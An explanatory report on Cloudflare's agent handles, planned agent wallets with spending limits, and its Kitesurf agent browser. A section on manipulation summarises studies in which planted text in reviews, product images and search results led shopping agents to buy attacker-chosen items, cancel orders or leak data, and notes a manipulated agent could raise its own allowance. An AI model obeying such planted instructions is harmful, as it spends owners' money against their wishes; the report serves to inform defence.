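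The request looked to him like consent phishing, in which a fraudster uses an app to get people to approve access to their real accounts, without needing their passwords. The site's address didn't reassure him, because anyone with $20 can register a name ending in .pay, and cloudflare.pay has no technical link to cloudflare.com. He found no wallet feature in his Cloudflare dashboard and no mention of one in the documentation. When he asked Cloudflare's own AI assistant, the answer was that the site was an attack. He tried to report it but couldn't log in to HackerOne, the service through which Cloudflare takes security reports. After more searching, he learned that the site was genuine.

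Customers can now avoid most of this confusion by starting from Cloudflare's documentation, which links to cloudflare.pay. But sellers may face a similar problem later. A fraudster could buy a domain such as cloudflarepayments.pay, ericlaw's example, and give agents convincing names under it. A person skimming a list of customers might miss the difference, although software that compares addresses exactly would detect it.

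Each Cloudflare account can reserve one handle, first come, first served. Reserving a handle does not guarantee a wallet later. A visitor to example.cloudflare.pay learns that someone has reserved "example" but not who.

### How permanent the name is

Once an owner claims a handle, Cloudflare offers no way to change it, release it or move it to another account, and says this applies even after a rebrand. An owner with a problem can only contact customer support. Cloudflare, however, may reject or reclaim a reservation "for any reason".

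A company that changes its name could therefore be left with agents that still use the old one. The ban on moving handles could cause trouble sooner. If an employee reserves the company's name from a personal account and then leaves, or a web agency reserves it from its own account, the company has no standard way to get it back. A business should reserve its handle from an account that it controls and expects to keep.

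Cloudflare doesn't explain these rules, but there are reasonable arguments for them. If owners could sell their handles, a fraudster could buy one with a good reputation, and if owners could change handles freely, one who had cheated sellers could start again under a new handle. Cloudflare also needs some power to take handles away from impostors, but the published rules list no grounds for doing so and provide no notice period or appeal.

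The rules also don't cover what happens to a handle when its owner closes the Cloudflare account. Cloudflare might retire the name permanently, which would take away the identity of the owner's agents but also prevent anyone else from using it. If Cloudflare made the name available again, a stranger could reserve it and appear to sellers to be the previous owner.

Something similar already happens with email. When a company lets its domain lapse, whoever registers it next can receive the company's mail, including password reset messages. The Python Package Index, where programmers publish Python software, now watches for lapsed domains. According to the developer Simon Willison, it checks the status of any email domain it has not checked in the past 30 days. Sellers that recognise customers by handle may need a similar precaution, such as storing an agent's public key with its name and investigating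 when the key changes.

Until Cloudflare publishes a rule, it would be unwise to identify a customer in a contract by handle alone. An owner who plans to close or merge accounts should ask Cloudflare about the handle first.

### Names for individual agents

One handle can cover several agents. In Papper's example, the owner of the handle "example" has a research agent called research.example.cloudflare.pay. The first word identifies the agent, the second identifies the owner's account, and the rest identifies Cloudflare's naming service. If the owner named another agent purchasing.example.cloudflare.pay, a seller that already knew the customer could see that the new agent belonged to them. The seller could then offer one free trial to the whole organisation.

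Papper compares the design with the domain name system, which lets people type a website's name and looks up the numeric address that computers use, since few people could remember the number. A handle would similarly stand in for the public key that a seller uses to check an agent's signature. An employee could then approve research.example.cloudflare.pay as a customer without recognising a long string of random characters.

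A second advantage of domain names is that a website can keep its name when it moves to a server with a different numeric address. Similarly, an owner whose private key leaked could attach a new key to the old handle and keep the agent's standing with sellers. Papper doesn't promise this, but it would be one of the best reasons to use a name.

The comparison doesn't yet hold in practice. Anyone can look up a website's numeric address through the domain name system. A handle's page, however, contains no key, and Cloudflare has not published a way for sellers to use the name to find the key. Papper writes that Cloudflare is not trying to define its own schema and will seek to adopt those that develop through the x402 Foundation, the industry body behind the payment protocol.

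Agents that share a handle also share a reputation. If a badly written research agent floods a seller with requests, the seller might block only that agent, or it might block every name that ends in example.cloudflare.pay. An agent's name can also reveal too much. A seller visited by an agent called "acquisitions" may guess what the agent's owner is planning.

### Company names claimed by strangers

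Prince said in a statement quoted by The Defiant that Cloudflare can "give agents a face" by linking them to the person or organisation that owns them. Under the published rules, however, a handle leads only to a Cloudflare account, whose holder chose the name without having to show any right to it.

Complaints about this soon appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. InfoQ reports that a commenter called merek found his company's name and several variants already taken. "Without domain validation, what is this user's intention other than fraud/impersonation?" he asked. He said someone was already confusing his customers by running a website under his brand.

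Some clashes have innocent explanations, since unrelated companies often share a name and the first to register it may have as good a claim as the second. Several variants of one name are harder to explain. Each account gets one handle, so the variants must have come from several accounts, though these may belong to different people. The limit is unlikely to stop a determined squatter, who can open more accounts or have an AI agent open them.

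An impostor can do little with a handle for now, because the handle cannot send or receive money and its page is nearly empty. The risk will grow when the wallets open. They are meant to receive money as well as spend it, so a customer could pay an impostor by mistake. An impostor's agent could also draw complaints from sellers while using another company's name.

Cloudflare's remedy is its general abuse form, where people can report trademark infringement, abuse or spam. The rules don't specify what evidence a complainant needs, how long a decision takes, or whether the rightful owner then gets the name. Cloudflare helps its customers more with lookalike domains. In June, Cloudflare (2026) described a tool that drafts cease-and-desist letters to the holders of such domains. The letter is formal for exact copies of a trademark, standard for names that differ by one character, and friendly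 for possible accidents.

Owners of ordinary domains are also covered by longer-established dispute rules. Trademark law was one of the first fields that had to adapt to the internet, according to *The New Cybersquatters* (2020), because big brands wanted control of the domain names associated with their products. The law firm Traverse Legal's guide, *Cybersquatting Web3 Domain Names*, says the organisations that run the domain system can transfer a squatter's name to the trademark owner. A handle is a subdivision of Cloudflare's own domain, so those procedures probably don't apply to it directly. A company would have to persuade Cloudflare or go to court.

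Another Hacker News commenter, nikolay, objected to how Cloudflare opened reservations. He said Meta had handled reserved usernames better by giving people advance notice and an equal start. He couldn't get his own username and wrote that this pushed him away from the product.

Cloudflare does not appear to have changed the rules since. A later copy of its *FAQ*, dated 27 August, has the same rules and no domain check.

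### Proving a name through an existing domain

The domain validation that merek wanted is a common technique. A service gives the applicant a random code to place in the domain's settings or at a particular address on the website. If the service finds the code there, the applicant must control the domain. Companies that issue security certificates for websites run such checks, and the social network Bluesky lets people use a domain they control as their username.

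Cloudflare could do this more easily than most companies, because it already knows which account manages example.com if that site is behind its network. It could have reserved the handle "example" for that account for a few weeks before opening it to everyone.

That would have caused other problems, because the owners of example.com and example.org might both want the handle "example", and a developer with no website would have had to wait. A simpler option would be to keep first come, first served and show a verified domain on the handle's page for owners who have one. Sellers could then tell which names had been verified, and nobody would need to decide who has the best claim to a handle.

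A domain check would have solved only part of merek's problem. His impersonator already runs a website and could pass the check for that site's address, because the check proves control of a domain, not honesty. But the seller would at least see the address and could compare it with the real company's.

Domains are not permanent either. Traverse Legal says people rent them rather than own them. Willison, who has the domain datasette.io, wrote in 2024 that the whole .io ending might disappear with a few years' notice after Britain agreed to give up the Chagos Islands, the territory .io is assigned to. Still, people can usually move a domain to another registrar, sell it or let it go. Cloudflare currently allows none of these with a handle.

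A business that already has a domain could, in principle, name its agents under that domain and keep control of the names. A business without one can buy a domain from Cloudflare, whose *Registrar API* lets a program search for names, check prices and register one. The handle, by contrast, is free, and Cloudflare plans to connect it to a wallet. A cautious owner could use both, with the handle for sellers that ask for it and the domain as the lasting public name.

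### What a lasting name reveals

Search Engine Journal points out that referral bonuses, first-order discounts and usage tiers, like free trials, assume one person per account. A handle makes it harder to claim an offer more than once, but doesn't prevent it, since one person can hold several Cloudflare accounts.

The same name also lets sellers connect purchases that the owner would rather keep separate. Suppose an energy company's agent buys wind measurements from one provider, land records from another and grid maps from a third. Each sale reveals little by itself, but if the providers compare their records, or someone steals and combines them, the shared name makes it possible to see that one company is probably planning a wind farm, and roughly where.

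Under the current rules, an owner who wants two unconnected identities needs two Cloudflare accounts. Giving each agent its own name doesn't keep the identities separate, because all the names end in the same handle.

Anonymous credentials, which Cloudflare itself argued for in April, are one technical way to avoid this kind of tracking. They let a visitor prove one fact, such as having passed a check, without giving a name. In well-designed systems, two sites that compare records can't tell that they served the same visitor. But a seller can't build up a history with such a visitor, so these credentials suit one-off access better than a long business relationship.

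Showing the handle is optional, which Roberts describes as a way to remain pseudonymous. An owner can also choose a handle unrelated to the business, such as a random pair of words, which sellers could recognise without knowing whose it is. The owner has to decide this before reserving the handle, because they can't change it afterwards. Even with such a handle, a single invoice showing the company's name could reveal who was behind all the earlier purchases.

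How optional the name is will depend on sellers. Search Engine Journal notes that a site can refuse to serve agents that don't identify themselves. Sites might also charge more for anonymity. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that Prince expects some sites to charge agents less if they explain why they are visiting. Explaining a visit doesn't identify the owner, but sites could easily offer a similar discount to named agents.

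Hiding the handle may not be enough to stop sellers from linking an agent's purchases, because payments can be traced too. Stablecoin transfers on a public blockchain such as Base publicly show the sending and receiving addresses. If an agent showed its handle to one seller and paid others anonymously from the same address, that seller could find the other payments. Cloudflare has not said whether each Virtual Wallet will have its own address, which owners who want to keep their purchases private would need to know before giving an agent any money.

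## Setting an agent's spending limits

Cloudflare Wallets will let an owner set in advance how much an agent can spend, which sellers it can pay, and how large a single payment can be. Cloudflare had not released the wallets by early December 2026, so the announced design could still change.

### From the owner's balance to the agent's key

Going by Papper's description, an owner would set up an agent like this:

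1. The owner adds money to the Account Wallet.
2. The owner creates a Virtual Wallet for the agent.
3. The owner sets an allowance, which is the most the Virtual Wallet can spend in total or in a period such as a week.
4. The owner lists approved merchants, and the wallet rejects payments to anyone else.
5. The owner sets a maximum transaction, the largest single payment the wallet will make.
6. The owner gives the agent an API key, which it uses to pay from the Virtual Wallet.

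Papper introduces the three limits with "such as", so Cloudflare may add others. He doesn't say whether an owner must set all three.

An agent that stays within its limits pays without asking anyone. When a user reaches a limit, they can ask someone with authority over the Account Wallet to raise it or approve a one-time addition of money. Papper also expects a person to review unusual activity, such as unexpectedly fast spending. He doesn't define "fast" or say whether the agent can keep paying during the review. If it can, it could make hundreds of payments before anyone reviews them.

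The announcement is also unclear about where an agent's money is held. Papper sometimes writes of delegating spending, which suggests that a Virtual Wallet draws on the owner's balance like a company credit card. Elsewhere he writes of adding funds to Virtual Wallets, which sounds more like a prepaid card. If Cloudflare's software miscounted, a wallet with a $10 limit that draws on a shared balance of $16,000 might pay out $15, while a prepaid wallet holding $10 couldn't.

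Cloudflare's wallets aren't available yet, but developers can already use its software to let an agent pay for MCP tools over x402, with the option of having a person approve payments. They need a wallet from another company, though, and few people will want to approve every three-cent purchase.

### How much an owner can lose

Papper's first example is an agent with $10 to spend on trying out APIs. He reasons that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and that $10 is plenty when a trial costs a few cents. It pays for 333 calls at three cents each, or 38 at 26 cents, the average x402 payment according to the tracker that The Defiant cites. The owner can lose at most $10 if the allowance is a single sum, but the agent can spend $520 in a year if it renews every week.

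His other example is a company that gives every employee $100 a week for AI inference. With 40 employees, the allowances for four weeks add up to:

40 employees × $100 × 4 weeks = $16,000

The Account Wallet's balance also limits spending, so the most the company can lose is the total of the allowances or the money it has put in, whichever is smaller. Putting in $6,000 caps the loss at that amount, but the money will run out halfway through the second week if everyone spends their full allowance.

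A company could deposit all $16,000 at the start or add $4,000 every Monday. Normally the choice makes little difference, since the allowances already limit spending to $4,000 a week. But if someone breaks into the company's Cloudflare account and raises the limits, they could spend the whole balance, so weekly deposits reduce the potential loss.

One-time overrides add to the allowances. Twenty overrides of $50 each would raise the company's possible spending from $16,000 to $17,000, if the balance covered it.

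Cloudflare has not said when the weekly allowances renew. If they all renew at midnight on Sunday, a fault that affects every agent could use up $4,000 just before midnight and another $4,000 just after. Applying the limits to any seven consecutive days would prevent this.

### Payments made at the same moment

These limits also depend on the wallet counting correctly when several payments arrive at once. InfoQ points out that agents often act in parallel, so software could check several payments against the same allowance before deducting any of them.

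Suppose an agent has a $10 allowance and sends $1 to each of 15 data providers at the same moment. The wallet's software checks the remaining allowance for each payment but subtracts the money only after approving it. It therefore finds $10 all 15 times and approves every payment, so the agent spends $5 more than its allowance.

The overspend could be much larger if the owner allows large payments. With a maximum transaction of $10, 15 simultaneous payments of $10 could all pass the same check and total $150. With a maximum of 50 cents, 15 payments would total at most $7.50, which is within the allowance. A low maximum transaction therefore helps guard against this fault, although enough simultaneous payments could still exceed the allowance.

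Software usually prevents the problem by reserving the money before approving the payment. It checks the allowance and subtracts the payment in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. The first $1 payment reduces the allowance to $9 before the software checks the next one. After ten payments nothing is left, and the software rejects the other five. If a reserved payment later fails, the software adds the dollar back to the allowance.

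*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter version. Before the payment provider receives any instruction, a ledger records the payee and a spending limit for each payment, and the total of these limits must stay within the budget. A retry reuses the original entry's identifier, so the ledger doesn't treat it as a new purchase. Nothing removes or lowers an entry. That makes the budget very hard to exceed, but it can leave money unused, because a $1 limit takes up $1 of the budget even if the merchant charges only 60 cents.

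In *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for APIs, the software adds up the day's settled or used payments and blocks any new payment that would take the total over the daily budget. A total like this leaves out payments that the software has approved but not yet recorded, so the software needs another way to count them.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested several ways of sharing a budget. In each trial, three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each tried to make one call to the model at the same time. A call cost 23 units, so three cost 69. (A unit was a thousandth of a cent.) Khan ran 30 trials of each arrangement:

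| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed per trial | Units spent per trial | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared budget, no reservation | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One shared budget, money reserved first | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

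Reserving money stopped the overspending, but it also blocked a call the agents could have afforded. The price of a model call depends on the length of the answer, so the software reserved 31 units for each call to be safe. Two reservations came to 62 units, which exceeded the budget, although two calls would have cost only 46. Splitting 60 units three ways left each agent with 20, too little for any call. A wallet paying a fixed price could reserve the exact amount and avoid most of this waste.

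Khan deliberately wrote the fault into the program and used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 trials show how the fault works but not how common it is. The fault does happen in practice. Khan's collection of public bug reports and related requests includes 11 entries about budgets that failed when agents split up work.

In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that hands work to another also gives it part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. The software initially accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could give a helper minus $5 and end up with $15. The developers fixed this in the next version.

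An owner could split a budget by giving each agent its own Virtual Wallet. But $10 divided among 15 agents leaves each with about 66 cents, so none could make a $1 purchase.

InfoQ noted in August that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance handles simultaneous payments, and Cloudflare's wallet documentation doesn't cover this. Once the wallets open, an owner could test it by setting a $1 allowance and having an agent send 15 payments of 10 cents at once. If more than ten go through, the allowance isn't a firm limit. A result of only ten would be encouraging, but one test can't rule out a fault that depends on timing.

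### Rules that connect one purchase to another

More broadly, InfoQ argues that the three limits form a budget but not a policy. Each one compares the current payment with a fixed number or list, and the allowance accounts for earlier payments only by adding them up. An owner therefore can't set the wallet to avoid buying the same thing twice, or to ask before the first purchase from a new seller.

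Suppose an agent with a $10 allowance and a $5 maximum transaction buys a set of rainfall records for $4. The program then crashes and loses the file. When it restarts, the agent buys the same records from another provider for $4. Both providers are on the approved list, both payments are below the maximum, and the $8 total is within the allowance. The second purchase breaks none of the wallet's limits, even though it wastes $4.

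Catching a duplicate purchase requires evidence that two payments were for the same thing. The payee and price don't show that, especially when the sellers are different. The agent's own program is a better place for a rule against duplicates, because it has access to the agent's current task. It could record every purchase and check that record before paying, as long as the record survives a crash. InfoQ advises teams to ask whether their spending policy is in the wallet or in the application.

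An owner could come closer to having the agent ask before its first purchase from a merchant by approving only a few merchants and adding another whenever the agent finds one worth paying. Papper doesn't say whether an override can add a merchant, but an owner could presumably edit the list by hand.

A short merchant list conflicts with the product's main purpose. Papper wants agents to explore "dozens or hundreds of services", and an agent can't try a service if its owner has to approve the seller first. If Cloudflare makes the merchant list optional, an owner could use two Virtual Wallets to avoid this. One would have $10 and no list, for trials. The other would have a larger allowance and could pay only the provider that the agent and its owner eventually chose.

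InfoQ adds that other companies' wallets have the same weakness, because providers generally offer limits instead of a language for writing policies. Some do offer more than Cloudflare has announced. Solana's *Wallet policies*, written for developers on the Solana blockchain network, describes an ordered list of rules that can allow a payment, deny it or hold it until a person decides. The system also records which version of the rules applied to each payment, which helps an owner find out why a bad one went through. But an approval step doesn't solve the problem InfoQ describes by itself, since the rule would still have to check whether the agent had paid that merchant before.

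### Manipulation, theft and bad judgement

An agent can also waste money because a web page manipulated it, because someone stole its API key, or because it simply chose badly. The three limits help to different degrees:

| Problem | Allowance | List of approved merchants | Maximum transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a page manipulates the agent | Caps the total loss | Blocks unknown sellers, but not bad purchases from approved ones | Blocks purchases above the limit |
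| A thief uses the agent's API key | Caps the loss until the allowance renews | Keeps the thief from paying their own account | Slows the thief down |
| The agent makes a poor or repeated purchase | Caps the total loss | Helps little if the seller is legitimate | Blocks one large mistake, but not many small ones |

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a product review, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. This works because the AI model receives the owner's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably treat only the request as instructions.

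In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in a simulated online shop. They ran two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each on both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment had 264 attack cases and 3,168 runs. In 1,872 of these runs, the attacker could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller controls, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. In the rest, the attacker tampered with the owner's request, which is much harder to do in real life.

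Attacks using text planted in the shop succeeded in 41.67% of runs against NanoBrowser with GPT-5 and 68.59% with Gemini. Against BrowserUse, they succeeded in about 53% of runs with either model. Some attacks aimed to cancel an order or reveal personal data instead of making a purchase, and spending limits don't stop an agent from leaking an address.

Attacks designed to make the agent buy something worked best when the attacker's product resembled what the owner wanted. When the two products were in the same category, the attacks succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% when they weren't. Attacks with similar products rarely disrupted the agent's assigned task, so an owner who asked for headphones would usually still get headphones and might never notice that the attack had changed which pair the agent bought.

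Cloudflare's three limits might not stop such a purchase, because the shop may be on the approved list and the price may be ordinary. The limits cap what the owner can lose, but they don't detect whether the agent chose freely.

More capable agents won't automatically be safer. When Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse directly at the planted text, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs, up from 70.8% when the agent had to navigate there from the homepage. Some agents had apparently avoided the attack only because they never reached the text. However, both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising planted instructions.

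Pictures can also mislead an agent. In a small test, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and left the text on the page unchanged. The agents chose that pack in 76.67% of cases, up from 10% with the original image. When the page also gave the pack a low rating, they chose it in 23.33% of cases.

A maximum transaction amount is more useful when manipulation raises the price. In one example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests of attacks that unfold over many steps, an agent looking for an inexpensive shirt saw options at $13.71 and $14.16. It bought one for $49.99 after reading planted text in the search results and on a product page that praised premium shirts. Without the planted text, agents in these tests chose at or near the cheapest option. A $20 maximum would have blocked the $49.99 purchase, but not the purchase of a $19 shirt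 that was no better than the $13.71 one.

Cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed order called a mandate authorises each payment. The AI model that interprets the owner's wishes also prepares the mandate. An attacker who hides instructions in a product description can change the agent's choice before anyone signs, so the signature is valid but the purchase isn't what the owner wanted. A payment made with the correct Virtual Wallet key would have the same weakness, because the key doesn't show why the agent chose the product.

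If a thief has the key, the approved list is the best defence. It limits them to merchants the owner has approved, so they can't send the agent's whole allowance to their own account. That makes theft less attractive, although the thief could still use up an AI inference budget or resell access to it. A maximum transaction of $1 does little to protect a $100 allowance, because a program can make 100 payments quickly. The thief can also come back when the allowance renews, so the owner needs to cancel the key soon after a theft. Papper doesn't describe how to do that. Whether an owner can recover stolen money depends on the payment system's rules for refunds and liability.

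The limits protect the owner only if the agent can't change them. Some coding agents already have tokens for managing their owner's Cloudflare account. Owners would be wise to make sure that no token an agent holds can control the Account Wallet, because a manipulated agent could use it to raise its own allowance.

Software errors can be expensive even without an attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step, were the most common cause in the wider collection of 110 entries, which also includes feature requests and known gaps. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection can't show how often they occur. The money went to companies that charge for AI models,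 but an agent spending from a wallet would be prone to the same kinds of error.

A spending limit has to track spending and act before the money is spent. Khan tested five existing tools with a cap of two cents, and all five let the agent exceed it in every one of 30 runs. Three counted the agent's steps instead of its spending, and the other two counted spending only after each call had finished.

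A wallet can enforce spending limits by blocking a payment before it happens. Suppose an agent keeps paying three cents to an API that returns only errors. Neither a per-transaction limit nor a list of approved sellers that includes this one will stop it. A $10 allowance will stop it after 333 payments, and an alert for unusually fast spending might prompt someone to check sooner.

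## How an agent reads a seller's pages with Cloudflare's browser

Before an agent can spend its allowance, it has to find out what sellers offer and at what price. Some sellers publish this as plain data, but many show it only on web pages made for people. In August 2026, later in the same week that it announced the wallet, Cloudflare released a beta of Kitesurf, a browser for AI agents only. Kitesurf can read large numbers of public pages cheaply, but it is poorly suited to logging in and checking out.

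### Why an agent needs a browser

An agent can download a page's HTML without a browser, but the HTML may not contain the information it needs. For example, a shop's server may send the page for a desk lamp with the price left blank, plus a script that fetches the price and fills it in. A browser runs that script, so the agent gets the page a customer would see.

The agent's AI model chooses what to read or click, and the browser does it and returns the result. Browser Run, Cloudflare's service for running browsers in its data centres, can return a page as HTML, Markdown, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which lists the page's elements by role and name. Cloudflare recommends the tree for agents because they don't have to interpret raw code or pixels. The lamp's order button would appear in the tree as a button named "Add to basket".

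Browser Run normally uses Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Martinho, Constant and colleagues argue in *Introducing Kitesurf* that Chromium needs too much memory and processing power for every agent to have its own copy. Agents have no use for tabs, themes, extensions or syncing between devices, so Kitesurf leaves them out. Jerky scrolling or a line that is a pixel out of place also hardly matters to an agent.

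The team built the first version of Kitesurf in twelve weeks, using AI agents to speed up programming. According to Nugraha's *Cloudflare Kitesurf* (2026), the idea came from obscura, a small browser engine whose author is 16. For reading and drawing pages, the team reused parts of Firefox and of Blitz, an open-source engine. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Announces Kitesurf, a Browser Engine for Agents* (2026) reports that Blitz's creator, Nico Burns, had spent two and a half years on it and had no part in building Kitesurf.

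### One page load, step by step

Kitesurf runs on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running code on its network. Its parts run in separate isolates, which are compartments that cannot read each other's memory. Following the description by Martinho and colleagues, an agent that wants a screenshot of the lamp page gets it like this:

1. The agent's software sends the page's address to the Engine, the only part that outside programs can contact. The Engine holds the session and accepts many of the commands that Chrome accepts, so existing automation tools can use it.
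2. The Engine downloads the page and its scripts through a component called SandboxOutbound. No other part of Kitesurf can reach the internet directly.
3. PageScript, which gets a new isolate for each page, turns the HTML into a structured model of the page and runs the shop's scripts. One of them fetches the lamp's price, again through SandboxOutbound.
4. PageRenderer takes the finished page from PageScript, arranges the text and draws the image.
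5. The Engine returns the image to the agent.

An agent that wants only the text doesn't need the drawing step.

Some websites use scripts that generate and run new code. Workers blocks this for security reasons, so Kitesurf passes the code to a second JavaScript engine that runs inside the first. The team calls this less than optimal and plans to drop the second engine once Workers allows such code to run directly.

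Only the Engine stores the state of a session, so if PageRenderer gets stuck, the Engine can stop it, start another and repeat the request. The team decided that a fault should produce a blank frame or a missing element rather than end the session. That is sensible for a program that reads thousands of pages, but it is risky for a shopper because if the missing element is the delivery charge, the page may still look complete and the agent will compare the wrong totals. A shopping agent that uses this browser should check that it has received every figure it needs.

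### Opening pages that nobody has vetted

An agent comparing prices opens whatever its search turns up, whereas people mostly visit sites they know. Each page runs its own code. Without barriers between sites, code on a fake lamp shop could try to read a real shop's cookies, which often keep a customer logged in.

Kitesurf therefore treats every page as untrusted. Each page has its own isolate and cookie store, and SandboxOutbound blocks requests that break its rules. Sessions start fresh, so a malicious page can't access data from earlier jobs.

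None of this prevents prompt injection. Nugraha quotes a Hacker News commenter who thinks the isolates protect "the wrong half", since the greater danger is an agent that reads untrusted pages and then acts on them. The commenter is right about the danger, but Martinho and colleagues list prompt injection among their top concerns and don't claim that isolation solves it.

Cloudflare has since added a setting to Browser Run that restricts a session to approved web addresses. An agent restricted to one shop's site could not use the browser to send its owner's details to another site, even if a product review contained instructions to do so. The setting is less useful for an agent meant to find new sellers. Cloudflare's announcement of the setting did not mention Kitesurf.

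### The benchmark

Cloudflare tested Kitesurf and Chromium on 14 web addresses and published the medians of five runs. Chromium came from a "warm pool", meaning copies of it were already running when the jobs arrived.

| Measure | Kitesurf | Chromium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time, screenshot | 380 ms | 1,173 ms | 3.1 times less |
| Processor time, HTML extraction | 229 ms | 877 ms | 3.8 times less |
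| Memory, screenshot | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB | 4.7 times less |
| Memory, HTML extraction | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB | 7.0 times less |
| Elapsed time, screenshot | 1,148 ms | 637 ms | 1.8 times longer |
| Elapsed time, HTML extraction | 820 ms | 472 ms | 1.7 times longer |

(A MiB, or mebibyte, is about a million bytes.)

Kitesurf uses less memory but keeps it for longer, so the saving in memory alone exaggerates how many more jobs a server could do. Multiplying memory by elapsed time gives a fairer comparison. For HTML extraction:

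Kitesurf: 39.4 MiB × 0.820 s = 32.3 MiB-seconds

Chromium: 273.7 MiB × 0.472 s = 129.2 MiB-seconds

The saving is therefore about 4 times, not 7. For screenshots, the same calculation gives 2.6 times instead of 4.7. Both results depend on each browser holding the stated amount of memory for the whole job. They exclude the memory that warm copies of Chromium occupy between jobs, and including it would favor Kitesurf.

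A server with 16 GiB of memory can hold 59 copies of Chromium or 415 of Kitesurf. At the speeds in the table, Chromium would finish about 125 extractions a second and Kitesurf about 506, or about four times as many. Either rate would keep more than 100 processor cores busy, so a real server would probably run out of processing power before memory. Kitesurf would then finish 3.8 times as many extractions as Chromium, which is nearly the same gain.

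Martinho and colleagues attribute most of Kitesurf's slowness to drawing and compressing images. This is hard to reconcile with their table, which shows that Kitesurf also takes 1.7 times as long as Chromium to extract HTML, a task that should need no image. A screenshot takes 328 ms longer than an extraction in Kitesurf and 165 ms longer in Chromium, so drawing and compression seem to explain only about 160 ms of the 511 ms gap in screenshot times. Kitesurf's processor is busy for just 229 ms of an 820 ms extraction, so much of the delay may come from waiting for the network or another component.

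The 14 addresses are also easy ones. According to Nugraha, they include Wikipedia, Hacker News, three newspapers and several versions of a simple to-do list. Nugraha thinks they represent reading articles reasonably well but represent a checkout poorly. Nugraha works for eesel AI, which sells customer-support agents and does not make a browser.

### What the standards tests measure

At launch, Kitesurf passed more than 215,000 of the Web Platform Tests, which browser makers share to check whether their software follows web standards. Cloudflare soon raised the figure to 235,000, and its documentation page, *Kitesurf*, still listed that number in mid-November. Across the eight areas on the page, Kitesurf's pass rate ranges from 83% for handling web addresses to 99% for text encoding and text selection.

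These percentages don't show what share of websites will work. Copes (2026) explains in *Kitesurf* that each test checks one small behaviour, while a real site combines thousands of them with outside scripts, unusual styling and sometimes bot checks. An agent can't order from a shop whose order button depends on an unsupported feature, even if the rest of the page works.

The score probably also overstates Kitesurf's abilities somewhat, because the AI agents that helped write it used these same tests as their targets. The team knew the tests had limits and also compared Kitesurf with Chromium on real websites, step by step. It hasn't published a success rate for those comparisons, which would be more useful to a buyer than the 235,000 figure.

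### Choosing between Kitesurf and Chromium

A Browser Run customer can switch to Kitesurf by adding "browser=kitesurf" to a request. Kitesurf suits short jobs on public pages, such as collecting prices, reading an API's documentation or saving a page as a PDF. Cloudflare recommends Chromium for playing video, for WebGL (which websites use for 3D graphics), for long logged-in sessions, and for bot checks that examine how a browser sets up an encrypted connection.

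Copes suggests trying Kitesurf first and repeating the job in Chromium if the result is incomplete. Suppose an agent extracts 100 pages and Kitesurf fails on 20 of them. If a failed attempt uses as much as a successful one, the total is:

100 × 32.3 + 20 × 129.2 = 5,814 MiB-seconds

Chromium alone would need 12,920, so this approach saves more than half even if Kitesurf fails on 20% of pages. It saves something as long as Kitesurf succeeds on more than a quarter of the pages. But it is slower, at an average of 0.91 seconds a page instead of 0.47, and it works only if the software detects the failures.

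Checkouts are harder for Kitesurf because many shops require an account, and Martinho and colleagues give a ten-minute logged-in session as an example of what it can't yet do. A quick guest purchase might work on some sites, but Cloudflare hasn't published a test of one. Nugraha quotes a Hacker News commenter who spent a day visiting websites without a browser and concluded that the obstacle was identity and almost never rendering.

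Chromium doesn't remove that obstacle either. Cloudflare identifies requests from both browsers as bot traffic, and a login page may still stop the agent. Browser Run lets the agent pause while a person takes over the live session, logs in and hands control back. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent searches Amazon and picks a product, then asks a person for help when it has to log in to buy it.

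Browser Run closes a browser after 60 seconds without activity, though customers can extend this to as long as ten minutes, according to eesel AI's *Cloudflare Kitesurf alternatives* (2026). An agent that waits an hour for its owner to approve a purchase may therefore have to start again.

### Development up to December 2026

In late September, Cloudflare's *The road to the agentic browser* (2026) announced faster handling of page structure and support for WebMCP. Kitesurf's gaps in displaying pages matter less on a shop that uses WebMCP to offer agents functions to call. The benchmark in the documentation still dated from the launch in mid-November, so it may not reflect these improvements.

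Cloudflare published Kitesurf's code in mid-November under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Open-Sources its Kitesurf Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the release came three months after the company promised it. Developers can now run Kitesurf on their own computers, find out why a shop's page displays wrongly, and propose a fix.

In *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare's open-source browser for AI agents* (Zorz, 2026), "self-host" mostly means running a separate copy in one's own Cloudflare account. This requires a paid Workers plan, because Kitesurf uses a Workers feature to create an isolate for each page. The open code therefore does little to reduce a business's dependence on Cloudflare.

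A self-hosted copy also has no built-in login. Copes warns that its address is public by default and easy to guess, and that anyone who finds it can browse the web through the copy at the owner's expense. He advises switching on Cloudflare's access control before deploying the browser, because otherwise strangers could use it for a while. Cloudflare's *Kitesurf is now open source* (2026) also tells users to add protection, and still describes the browser as experimental.

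#### Pricing

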